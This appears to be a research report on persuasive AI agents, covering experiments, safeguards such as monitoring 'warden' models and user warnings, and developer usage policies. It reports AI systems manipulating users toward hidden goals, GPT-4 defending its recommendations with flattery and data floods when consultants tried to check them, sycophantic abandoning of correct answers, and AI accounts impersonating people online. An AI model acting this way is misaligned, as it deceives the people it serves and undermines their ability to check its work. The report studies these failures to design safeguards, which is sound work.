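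There is also good evidence that people miss the errors. Participants in the bunking experiments did not reliably rate the misleading agent as worse, and questioning an agent may not help. MIT Sloan describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group employees tried to validate a model's suggestions for a business case, and the model defended its original answer more strongly as they challenged it more. Other models have abandoned correct answers under pressure, so whether an agent keeps or changes its answer is weak evidence of who is right.

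The fourth step is a judgment about what people ought to do, and Sundaram and Alwar leave it unstated. It is plausible, since we already let others test medicines whose purity we can't check ourselves. But it holds only if the guardrail prevents more harm than it causes. A guardrail that blocked most true arguments along with the false ones could fail that test.

### Why people argue less with an AI

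People may also miss an agent's errors because they don't argue with it. In *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was another participant. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against whatever the participant had said at the start, so only the label differed.

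People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly, using fewer negations, fewer words like "but" and "however", and fewer statements defending their own view. They were also persuaded more. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying with an AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable, and many described its position as hard-coded or said it couldn't genuinely hold an opinion.

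The researchers tested this explanation in three ways. The AI label's advantage shrank when they told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. It disappeared when they replaced the conversation with a message participants couldn't answer. These results are fairly strong evidence that arguing back matters, at least for low-stakes opinions like when to exercise. They may not apply to someone who has defended a conspiracy theory for years, who might argue even with an AI.

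Other research on the label's effect is mixed. Stanford (2025) describes a study by Tormala and Lu in which people were more receptive to opposing messages labelled as coming from AI, because they considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. That explanation doesn't require a conversation, so it fits poorly with Tomaino's findings on one-way messages. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* found little evidence that the AI's identity as the source drove persuasion. In the debates in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026), people who knew or suspected that AI was involved became more critical of the arguments. People may be critical without saying so, but nobody has tested whether that reconciles the findings.

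Arguing back is also different from checking the agent's claims. In Tomaino's account, it works by making people give reasons for what they already believe, which would protect a false belief as well as a true one. Whether less arguing is good or harmful therefore depends on whether the agent is right. An operator could encourage people to argue by telling them the agent is open to persuasion, but this would be deceptive if the operator had instructed it in the system prompt never to concede.

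### What a convincing case is worth

If persuadees can't check an agent's arguments, how much should a convincing one move them? Let $T$ mean that a claim is true and $E$ that the agent produces a convincing case for it. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(T \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(E \mid T)\,P(T) + P(E \mid \neg T)\,P(\neg T)}$$

Suppose someone starts at 50%, and the agent can build a convincing case for 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones. After hearing its case, the person should believe the claim with probability

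$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5} = 0.5$$

The case may be eloquent and full of facts, but the person would probably have heard one just as good if the claim were false. Now add a guardrail that lets the agent build a convincing case for only 30% of false claims:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = 0.75$$

With the guardrail, the same words justify a belief of 75%, so the agent is now worth listening to. If it can't produce a convincing case, belief should fall to 12.5%, whereas the unguarded agent's failure wouldn't change belief. A guardrail that blocked half of all cases, for true and false claims alike, would leave belief at 50%.

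In the bunking experiments, GPT-4o argued for mostly false conspiracy theories in 97% of conversations, and GPT-5.2 did so in 21%. If both models would argue for every true theory, a person who thinks a theory is 50% likely to be true should raise that to only 51% when GPT-4o argues for it, but to 83% when GPT-5.2 does. These figures are illustrative, because the experiments didn't measure how readily either model argues for true conspiracy theories.

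The calculation treats the agent's case as a single piece of evidence. A persuadee who can verify part of it, such as a genuine document, should weigh that part separately. The calculation also assumes that the persuadee knows how the agent behaves. Someone who believes in a guardrail that doesn't work will move to 75% for true and false claims alike, and would have been better off knowing there was no guardrail.

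*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models how someone who follows Bayes' rule responds to evidence that confirms what they already think. In its experiment, people talked to an AI agent while trying to discover a rule. The paper concludes that such conversations can produce beliefs "markedly divergent from reality", so even someone who reasons well can be misled by skewed evidence. An agent that can choose which side to argue may skew the evidence in this way. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models tended to favour positions that matched the judge's beliefs, which makes their choice of position a better guide to those beliefs than to whether the claim is true.

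*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* extends the worry to argument in general. It argues that AI far more persuasive than people but not reliably truthful would weaken our justification for any belief we form through argument. Philosophers call this "undercutting defeat". If a wall looks red and you learn that a red lamp is shining on it, its appearance no longer supports the belief that it is red, though you have no evidence that it is another colour. Similarly, if AI arguments are widespread and readers can't tell where an argument came from, the fact that it is convincing could stop being a reason to believe its conclusion, even if an honest person wrote it.

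In the equation, though, the result depends on the gap between $P(E \mid T)$ and $P(E \mid \neg T)$, and instability is only one of the things that can close it. The gap is also zero for a perfectly consistent agent that argues for whatever its operator wants.

### Objections

Human persuaders also reason inconsistently, and people are not usually restricted for it. In the study of susceptible people, humans and language models both used fallacious reasoning in about one in six conversational turns. If that rate is acceptable in people, it is unclear why it alone would justify guardrails for language models.

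The usual reply is about scale. Suppose 1,000 canvassers each talk to one voter, and each has an independent 10% chance of getting a certain fact wrong. About 100 voters will hear the error, almost certainly between 70 and 130. Now suppose one model talks to all 1,000 voters and has a 10% chance of having learned the fact wrong. The average number of voters who hear the error is still 100, but there is a 90% chance that none of them do and a 10% chance that all of them do, with no correct canvasser to contradict it.

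This is a good reason for guardrails, but it is an awkward one for Sundaram and Alwar. If a model changes its answer from chat to chat, its errors also vary, more like those of the canvassers. Scale is most dangerous when a flaw is stable, such as a false fact that the model repeats to everyone or a bias in the same direction in every conversation.

Competition might also limit the damage. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, takes the optimistic view that anyone whom one side uses a model to persuade will probably also hear from the other side, especially in an election. That works only if the other side can afford to take part and doesn't rely on a model with the same errors. McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, worries that a few powerful actors could dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that a society uses to discuss moral and political questions.

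A perfectly consistent persuader with a bad aim would still need guardrails, so another objection is that instability can't be the real reason for them. But the argument is only that instability is a sufficient reason under certain conditions, not that it is the only reason. An operator who fixes the instability has therefore dealt with only part of the problem, because fact-checking won't stop an accurate agent from talking someone into a loan they can't afford.

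Better reasoning could even make each error more harmful. Suppose an agent argues for something false in 20 of every 100 conversations and moves people 5 points on average. Its successor, which reasons better, does so in only 10 but moves people 10 points. The total movement towards falsehoods is 100 points in both cases, so halving the error rate has not reduced it. The movement towards truths has risen from 400 points to 900, which is a real benefit, but each person the better agent misleads is moved twice as far.

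It is uncertain whether reasoning and persuasiveness rise together like this. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the models' lead over expert humans mostly to the amount of information they provide, and meaningless padding persuaded other models nearly as well as real thinking did.

Instability also weakens guardrails. A truth constraint, for example, depends on the model's ability to identify accurate statements. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* found that models could hold coherent, persuasive debates but could not show that they understood argument quality or whether an argument had supporting premises. An earlier version of the paper links this to the shortcomings of language models as evaluators. The paper first appeared in 2025, so newer models may do better, but its findings are a reason not to assume that a model that argues well can also judge arguments.

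The size of the problem depends on how many of the agent's mistakes the checker shares. If an agent makes 10 false claims in every 100 and a checker with separate sources catches 80% of them, two get through. A copy of the same model might catch only 20%, because it shares most of the agent's errors, so eight get through. The word "outside" in the argument's conclusion therefore has to mean a separate source of information or judgment, not just a second prompt.

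### Does the process matter if the belief is true?

Suppose a parent refuses a measles vaccine for their child because they believe it contains a microchip. An agent changes their mind by telling them an invented story about a grieving family. Their new belief is true and the child is protected. Has anything gone wrong?

El-Sayed and colleagues would say yes. They distinguish outcome harms, which come from what a person ends up believing or doing, from process harms, which come from the persuader's methods. Rational persuasion can cause only outcome harms, as when good arguments for a healthier diet lead someone to an eating disorder. Manipulation also harms the person's autonomy, even if the outcome is good. They treat this as a wrong that other considerations can sometimes outweigh, so their view could permit the invented story in an extreme case.

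A developer also has practical reasons to monitor how a model persuades users. Outcomes depend on the person, so advice to count calories may help one user and harm another who is already underweight. People agree more widely that manipulation is wrong than they do about which outcomes are bad. And a developer can look for manipulation in a transcript without tracing everything the user did next.

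The opposing view is that what matters is whether people end up with accurate beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman used the term "veritism" for the approach of judging practices by how well they lead people to true beliefs. A strict veritist would ask why the child should bear the risk of measles so that the parent is persuaded only by respectable means. This is a serious challenge, since the parent's autonomy was already impaired while they believed in the microchip.

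But a veritist, who cares only about whether beliefs are accurate, can accept invented stories only if the persuader already knows which beliefs are accurate, and an unreliable agent can't be counted on to know. An invented story works about as well for a false belief as for a true one, so allowing such stories would produce accurate beliefs only as often as the agent or its operator happened to be right. Genuine evidence is usually easier to find for true claims, so the veritist has a reason to insist on a rational process whenever the persuader might be wrong.

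The persuadee's later beliefs also matter. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that the conversations built no lasting skill at telling true from false. This is uncomfortable for both sides, because it suggests that even a debunking agent that gives reasons may correct one false belief and leave the person just as vulnerable to the next.

Persuasion methods also don't divide neatly into good and bad. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, points out that a film of a factory farm may contain no explicit argument, yet a viewer who changes their mind because of what it shows can be responding rationally. But a historian who calmly presents only the flattering facts is being manipulative while appearing objective. McKenna also argues that a method likely to produce a rational change of mind may still be wrong to use, so showing that an agent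 persuades rationally doesn't settle whether an operator may deploy it.

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues that digital rhetoric, meaning technology built to change people's views, tends to undermine their ownership of those views. It proposes Socratic philosophy instead, which aims first at wisdom. By this standard, even an honest persuasion agent is suspect, because it starts with a conclusion and works towards it. That seems too strict for a debunking agent whose user knows its purpose and has agreed to hear the case.

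A possible compromise is to compare an agent's influence with that of a process most people consider fair. In a deliberative poll, randomly chosen citizens read balanced briefings, discuss a policy in small groups and question experts, and researchers measure how their views change. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt compared four such polls (2,460 participants in total) with an experiment on more than 4,000 Americans. Participants in the experiment discussed a topic with one of six frontier models or, in a control group, chatted about travel. Discussing a topic with a model tended to shift views in the same direction as deliberation had. The polls on US policy also reduced partisan polarisation, which the discussions with models did not.

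This is reassuring about the direction of influence in ordinary policy discussions, but not about agents arguing for one side. Kroner Dale and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments or a one-sided account. Their comparison wouldn't reveal a problem with the invented story about the grieving family if deliberation would also have made people more favourable to vaccines.

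For debunking, the dispute may matter less in practice than in theory. Evidence worked far better than stories and empathy in *Just the Facts*, so an operator who wants accurate beliefs would choose the honest method anyway. But when evidence fails to persuade someone, the operator still has to decide whether being right justifies a dishonest method.

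## Which safeguards have been tested, and how well do they work?

Several safeguards work in experiments, but each addresses only some of the ways a persuasion agent can fail. Balanced training helps a model accept good corrections and resist bad ones, a second model monitoring the chat can halve a manipulator's success, and a short warning makes people harder to persuade. Labelling an agent as AI has almost no effect on its influence. Human review, which Sundaram and Alwar recommended, can't keep up with the number of claims an agent makes, and the model may persuade reviewers who question it directly.

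### Training a model to accept good corrections

Developers can train a model to resist wrong arguments, but training for resistance alone tends to make it reject correct ones too. The adversarial fine-tuning of GPT-4o-mini carried this risk because the other side was always wrong, so the model could get a perfect score by always disagreeing. If the other side is right in a share $\lambda$ of the conversations, always disagreeing is correct in only $1 - \lambda$ of them. At $\lambda = 0.5$ this is no better than chance, so the model has to learn to judge the answers to score higher.

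Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, built this balance into a method they call Persuasion-Balanced Training. It starts from trivia questions with known answers:

1. Two small models answer a question separately and then discuss it.
2. At each turn, the researchers generate several alternative replies by giving the speaker different instructions, such as to argue from emotion or to resist. The alternatives form a tree of possible conversations.
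3. Each reply $y$ earns a point if its answer is correct, plus the points of all the replies $c(y)$ that branch directly from it:

$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \in c(y)} s(y')$$

4. The researchers pair alternative replies from the same point in a conversation and mark the higher-scoring one as preferred.
5. They discard surplus examples of resistance, which are more common than examples of acceptance, and train the model to favour the preferred reply in each pair.

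A reply gets credit for the correct answers it leads to. "I disagree" contains no answer, so it scores nothing by itself, but it scores 2 if two correct answers follow. A polite concession that leads to no correct answers scores lower.

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-70B on new trivia discussions. In half of them, the model had given the right answer and the other speaker proposed a wrong one, and in the other half the roles were reversed.

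| Training | Right answers kept (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Accepting only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Resisting only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

The model trained only to resist persuasion accepted few good corrections and was no better at keeping its right answers. The second result is surprising, but it varied a lot between training runs, and in some runs the model learned to refuse to answer questions at all. Mistral-7B showed the expected trade-off more clearly. It kept 65% of its right answers instead of 25%, but corrected only 22% of its wrong ones instead of 66%.

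Balanced training also helped the model withstand challenges that gave no reason to change an answer. Before this training, asking the 70B model "Are you sure?" lowered its accuracy from 73% to 40%. Afterward, its accuracy stayed at 73%. On a separate test of resistance to misinformation, balanced training cut the rate at which the model adopted false claims from 61% to 23%. Resistance-only training cut it further, to 15%.

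The method's main weakness is that the trained model learned to adopt whichever answer it gave the higher probability. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with about 96% accuracy whether a trained Llama-3.1-8B would change its answer, based on the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the proposed one. Knowing whether the proposed answer was correct did not significantly improve the prediction. The method therefore works when the model already gives the correct answer the higher probability, but it offers little protection against a falsehood that the model already rates as probable.

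*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to harder questions. Its test, DuET-PD, uses 2,246 multiple-choice questions, some about professional knowledge and some about safety, where the correct answer is the safe one. A model that answers correctly gets three turns of misleading arguments, while one that answers wrongly gets three turns of valid correction. After each turn, the researchers repeat the question without adding it to the conversation, so the check doesn't affect later answers.

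They used half the questions to train Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. "Resist" training rewarded the model for answering correctly and rebutting misleading arguments. "Holistic" training also rewarded it for accepting valid corrections. The table shows the results on the other half, along with those for a system prompt instructing the model to be cautious and critical.

| Safeguard | Safety: right answers abandoned (%) | Safety: wrong answers corrected (%) | Knowledge: right answers abandoned (%) | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected (%) |
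|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 71.7 | 96.7 | 98.7 |
| Cautious prompt | 81.1 | 87.3 | 94.8 | 98.6 |
| Resist training | 0.7 | 1.2 | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| Holistic training | 14.0 | 70.3 | 73.5 | 89.4 |

Holistic training worked almost perfectly on safety questions, but on knowledge questions the model still changed nearly three-quarters of its right answers under persuasion. This may be because safe answers resemble one another, so a model can learn what they have in common, while each knowledge question depends on a separate fact. The accuracy before any persuasion fits this explanation, since holistic training raised it from 72% to 89% on safety questions but left it at about 37% on knowledge questions. A debunking agent relies on many separate facts, so the knowledge results are probably the better guide to how it would perform.

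Both studies used multiple-choice or trivia questions and models from 2024, and newer work suggests that the problem persists. According to *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, no training-stage fix is yet established, and even carefully filtered training data can make a model sycophantic. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) describes a method that doesn't require retraining. It uses the model's own judgment to identify which words in a conversation carry pressure and which carry evidence, then makes the model attend less to the pressure and more to the evidence. When users combined a wrong claim with information that should have changed the model's answer, the method improved updating by an average of 13.2 percentage points compared with the best prompt. It presumably fails where the model's judgment fails, since a forged document could look like evidence.

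Safeguards can also work against each other. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that pushback can make a model either sycophantic or self-correcting, depending on how much it may write before it answers. Limits on message length, which removed AI's lead over coached debaters, might make an agent easier to talk out of a correct position, but nobody has tested message limits and pushback together.

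### A second model that watches the conversation

Training can't protect people from an operator who wants the agent to mislead them. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a safeguard on the user's side, a second language model called a warden. It reads every message between the user and the agent, but not the agent's private reasoning. After each message from the agent, the warden either does nothing or sends the user a private note with a risk level, a short warning and one concrete suggestion. It can't block or rewrite messages, and the user can ignore its notes.

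In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which files to share with a coding assistant, which plan to pitch to a board and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering the person towards a worse fund with a high broker's fee. The AI achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden reduced the AI's success rate by 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the board pitch. The 19-point reduction in hiring was not statistically significant.

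In a typical useful note, the warden pointed out that a broker kept pushing one fund after the user had worked out that another had a better expected return. It advised the user to stick to the calculation.

The warden also raised false alarms. When the agent was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. The warden flagged ordinary discussion of candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering in the hiring task, and honest advice about expected returns as possible manipulation in the investment task. Some of the wrong decisions did little harm, because people who refused a coding assistant access to a folder usually offered to send the specific files it needed.

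Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often people meet manipulative agents. Let $m$ be the share of conversations in which the agent is manipulative. If a bad decision costs as much as a good one is worth, the warden breaks even when

$$35.0\,m = 8.6\,(1 - m)$$

which gives $m \approx 0.20$. If fewer than about one conversation in five is manipulative, the warden would spoil more good decisions than it saved. But giving a stranger access to all your files is much worse than being slow to share one folder. If a successful manipulation does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the break-even share falls to about 2%. A warden therefore makes more sense for money and passwords than for everyday chat.

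Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations across 14 situations, with language models as the users. The warden cut the manipulators' success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%, but it also cut honest agents' success rate by 14.8 percentage points. A warden no more capable than the simulated user worked almost as well as one that matched the manipulator, with manipulators succeeding 13.5% of the time compared with 10.8%. This is encouraging because people could run a small model on their own device and keep their conversations private.

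The explanation in each note seems to help. In a smaller comparison, manipulators succeeded 23 points less often when the warden could explain its concern than when it could only send a fixed warning. However, the simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, so these results are better for comparing wardens than for predicting their effect on people. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that gives people even more information. It highlights the manipulative wording in a reply, names the tactic and suggests a possible hidden incentive behind it.

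The honest agents in these tests had no persuasive goal. A warden might constantly flag a debunking agent because it openly steers people towards a conclusion. The warden's instructions list signs such as false urgency, guilt and escalating pressure, so it might also miss an agent that calmly presents true but one-sided facts. Wachowiak and colleagues did not test either case.

### A short warning for the persuadee

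Preparing people before the conversation takes less effort. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told participants in one short written paragraph that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt a model to persuade or manipulate, and that a model may emphasise one side of an issue.

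In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The model argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle. Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warning reduced persuasion by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%).

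In absolute terms, the warning reduced the shift by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, only about a quarter of the 8.4-point average shift among people who got no warning. The two summaries differ because the researchers calculated a percentage for each topic and type of warning before averaging, and the size of the shift varied a lot between topics. The warning seems to have removed between a quarter and a half of the effect, which is still a lot for a one-paragraph warning.

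In the second experiment, some people also learned which position the AI would argue for. This detail made no detectable difference (a 3.5-point reduction, compared with 3.2 for the general warning). The warnings didn't significantly lower people's trust in AI overall, so they probably did more than make people suspicious of the technology.

The warning's main risk is that it may make people resist good arguments as well as bad ones. The experiments covered political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and Orchinik and Rand say that the effect on beneficial persuasion still needs testing. *Just the Facts* provides some evidence on this, since a warning about the AI's intentions made little or no difference to the effect of debunking. One hopeful explanation for the difference between the studies is that people who are on their guard discount weak arguments more than strong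 evidence. But the two studies used different warnings, topics and models, so comparing them can't establish this. Participants also read the warning just before the chat, and it could become less effective once people have seen it many times.

### Labels

Labelling a message or chatbot as AI seems to do much less than warning people about persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing.

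Gallegos and colleagues picked policies on which few people had firm views, to give any effect of an AI label a good chance to appear. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it. Yet they moved only about one point less than those who thought a human had written the message, and almost exactly as much as those who got no label. Neither difference was statistically significant. Older people reacted somewhat more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

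These were single messages, and the results might have been different in a conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) therefore tested a label in live chats between 1,500 UK adults and a persuasive agent running on GPT-5.6 Terra. People who saw no label moved 12.6 points towards the agent's position, and those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label moved 13.1. The experiment was large enough to rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

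Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but they already knew they were talking to an AI. Among those who saw no label, at least 98% still realised this, and 29.5% falsely remembered seeing a label. A label might matter more where AI is harder to recognise, as with the AI accounts that posed as survivors and counsellors on r/ChangeMyView.

When the researchers also disclosed the agent's aim and instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points. So knowing that they are talking to a chatbot doesn't seem to make people more careful unless they also know it is trying to persuade them. However, a dishonest operator can lie about its aim, and an honest one has a reason not to disclose it, because people who read the instructions thought worse of the campaign behind them.

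### Human review

Organisations often rely on a human in the loop, a person who checks the model's output before anyone acts on it. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and four colleagues, gives a reason for caution. MIT Sloan summarised this study of Boston Consulting Group employees. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports that 72 consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the model's replies. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the number of consultants at 244, so the 72 may be the subset who tried to validate the model's answers.

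When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first added more statistics to support it. If they kept pressing, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but didn't change its conclusion. After further challenges, it combined claims about its credibility with more logical arguments and friendly language about working together. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested data could overwhelm people and lead them to override their own expert judgment.

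The study is good evidence that asking a model to defend its answer is a poor way to check it, but weaker evidence that human review fails in general. Downes objects that the model was the 2023 version of GPT-4 and that the business case may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, a model that defends its recommendation isn't necessarily doing anything wrong. Walsh also gives no figure for how often the consultants accepted a bad recommendation. Many later models had the opposite fault and abandoned correct answers under pressure.

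The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat, and organisations to run separate "judge agents" that criticise the model's output. People who review a persuasion agent's transcripts already work outside the chat, so the agent can't respond to their doubts, but they still read text written to persuade.

### How much can people check?

Suppose an agent holds 5,000 conversations a day and makes 12 checkable claims in each, of which 4% are false. That produces

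$$5{,}000 \times 12 \times 0.04 = 2{,}400$$

false claims a day among 60,000. These are invented but fairly modest figures, since unconstrained models made about 37 claims per conversation in the contest with expert humans. Suppose also that a reviewer needs one minute per claim, which is optimistic, and catches 80% of the false ones.

An operator could have reviewers check everything before it goes out, have them check a sample afterwards, or limit the agent to claims they have already approved. For the last option, assume that the library has 300 claims with the same initial error rate, and that reviewers spend 30 minutes checking each one, with the same 80% success rate.

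| Method | Staff time | False claims that reach people each day | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every claim before sending | 1,000 hours a day | 480 | Every reply has to wait |
| Check 5% of conversations afterwards | 50 hours a day | 2,400, until reviewers fix the causes | Misses most one-off errors |
| Approve 300 claims in advance | 150 hours, once | 480 | The agent can't answer unexpected points |

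Checking everything would take 125 people working eight-hour days, which defeats the purpose of using a machine. Checking a sample is more practical, but it measures errors more than it prevents them. The reviewers would read 3,000 claims, catch about 96 false ones and estimate the error rate at 4%, give or take 0.7 percentage points.

A sample is much better at finding errors that the agent repeats. If a false claim appears in a share $f$ of conversations, the chance that it turns up at least once in a sample of $n$ is

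$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

A false claim that appears in 1% of the agent's conversations has a 92% chance of showing up in a sample of 250. One that appears only once a day has a 5% chance. Sampling therefore works well for a model with stable flaws but poorly for the kind that worried Sundaram and Alwar, because unstable reasoning produces different errors in different chats.

Approving claims in advance costs the least, and it makes the agent consistent because everyone hears claims from the same list. But the remaining errors are more concentrated, because the agent would repeat each of the two or three false claims that survive approval about 200 times a day. The agent would probably also be less persuasive. In the experiments after the shootings of Donald Trump and Charlie Kirk, a list of 15 checked facts had at most about a fifth of the effect of a conversation. An agent that chose from approved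 claims to answer each person's concerns should do better than a fixed list, but nobody has measured how much better.

An automated checker could make full review practical. In the *Levers* study, a model with web search rated claims much as professional fact-checkers did. If such a checker flagged 80% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones, it would flag 4,800 claims a day, which people could review in 80 hours instead of the 1,000 needed to check every claim. But the checker would still miss paltering (misleading people with true statements) and any falsehood that its own sources repeat.

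### Matching safeguards to failures

Inconsistency between chats has received the least attention because most safeguards check one conversation at a time. Models contradicted themselves much less when they answered related questions together, so an operator could have the model answer those questions in a single session and then include the answers in every chat. Nobody has tested this on a persuasion agent.

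Tampering is also hard to guard against. Someone who can edit the system prompt, as happened with Grok, can also delete a truth constraint from it. The edit wouldn't affect a warden on the user's side, which might detect the change in the agent's behaviour, but the warden couldn't identify a planted source without better information of its own.

In the table, "helped" means at least one experiment found a benefit, "possible" means there is reason to expect a benefit but no direct test, and a dash means the safeguard doesn't address the failure.

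| Safeguard | Wrong facts | Inconsistency | Yielding to pressure | Harmful aim | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced training | Helped, if someone offers a correction | Possible | Helped | – | – |
| Resistance-only training | – | – | Helped, but can block corrections | – | – |
| Truth constraint | Helped | – | – | Helped | – |
| Limits on length and speed | – | – | – | Helped, but would also weaken honest agents | – |
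| Warden | Possible | – | – | Helped | Possible |
| Short warning | Possible | – | – | Helped | Possible |
| "AI-generated" label | – | – | – | No detectable effect | – |
| Disclosure of aim and instructions | – | – | – | Helped, if truthful | Possible |
| Corrective conversation afterwards | Helped | – | – | Helped | Possible |
| Human review outside the chat | Possible | Possible, across many chats | – | Possible, if independent | Possible |
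| Claims approved in advance | Possible | Possible | Possible | – | – |
| **Still uncovered** | Errors that the agent and its checker share; one-sided use of true facts | Contradictions between chats | Long, skilled pressure on factual questions | Operators who refuse safeguards, when users have none of their own | Edited prompts and planted sources |

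## What do developers' policies and the law require?

As of December 2026, most rules that apply to persuasion agents restrict what operators may use them for or require operators to be open about them. Few require the agents' claims to be accurate. None of the main rules in force requires evidence that an agent reasons consistently, although European rules due in late 2027 come close to requiring this for agents that try to influence votes.

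### What developers allow

A developer's usage policy binds anyone who uses its models, and the developer can suspend those who break it. OpenAI has the strictest rule on politics. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban political campaigning and lobbying, as well as manipulation, deceit, impersonation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. The change log for this year's revision lists no change to the political rules.

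OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may ask ChatGPT to draft a speech for a person to deliver, but it may not run a chatbot that talks to voters or use a model to choose which voter gets which message. Individualised messages break the rule even if a human reviews each one. OpenAI restricts these uses because, it says, the public and governments need more time to adapt to AI.

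An agent that texts voters on a candidate's behalf would therefore break OpenAI's rules, even if it were honest and accurate. Agents that debunk conspiracy theories and most agents that argue about a policy would not be campaigning, but the bans on lobbying and manipulation could still apply to them.

Anthropic also used to ban campaign content broadly. According to its *Usage policy update* (2025), users complained that this blocked policy research, civic education and political writing, so the company narrowed the ban to deception, disruption of democratic processes and voter targeting. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The policy bans fake personas, hidden sponsorship, false political information and mass messages to voters that conceal their artificial origin, but it no longer has an explicit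 clause on voter targeting. It seems to allow an agent that discloses it is an AI and argues accurately for a candidate.

Anthropic also bans planting misleading sources for AI systems to find, the tactic that researchers suspect the Pravda network of using. It requires a qualified person to review some kinds of advice, including personal recommendations to buy a particular investment, before anyone relies on that advice. That rule would cover an agent that sells funds, but not one that explains in general terms how vaccines work.

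Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the loosest of the three and has not changed since December 2024. It has no ban on campaigning and no general ban on manipulating people. Several of its prohibitions apply only to content made "in order to deceive", so an agent that misleads people by mistake does not violate them.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political persuasion | Bans campaigning at scale and lobbying | Bans deceptive or disruptive uses | Bans deliberately misleading claims about government or democratic processes |
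| Impersonation | Bans it | Bans it if it misleads people | Bans it if undisclosed and meant to deceive |
| Manipulation | Bans it | Bans techniques that distort behaviour by impairing decisions | Bans deception only |
| Saying that the agent is an AI | No general duty in the policy | Requires it in the interface or at the start of each chat | Bans deceptive claims that a human alone wrote the content |

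None of the three companies asks operators to test an agent's accuracy or consistency before using it to persuade people.

### When would a developer hold back a model?

Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would make them add safeguards or delay a release. OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks in its first Preparedness Framework, a beta version from December 2023, but removed it from the list in April 2025. Under the criteria in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". The company said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

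The announcement doesn't specify which criterion persuasion failed. It can hardly be measurability, since many experiments have measured persuasion. The last criterion is the most likely, because most of a conversation's effect fades within months and a correction can undo a false belief. But an election result stands even if voters' opinions later drift back. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* to dropping persuasion entirely.

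eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 update.

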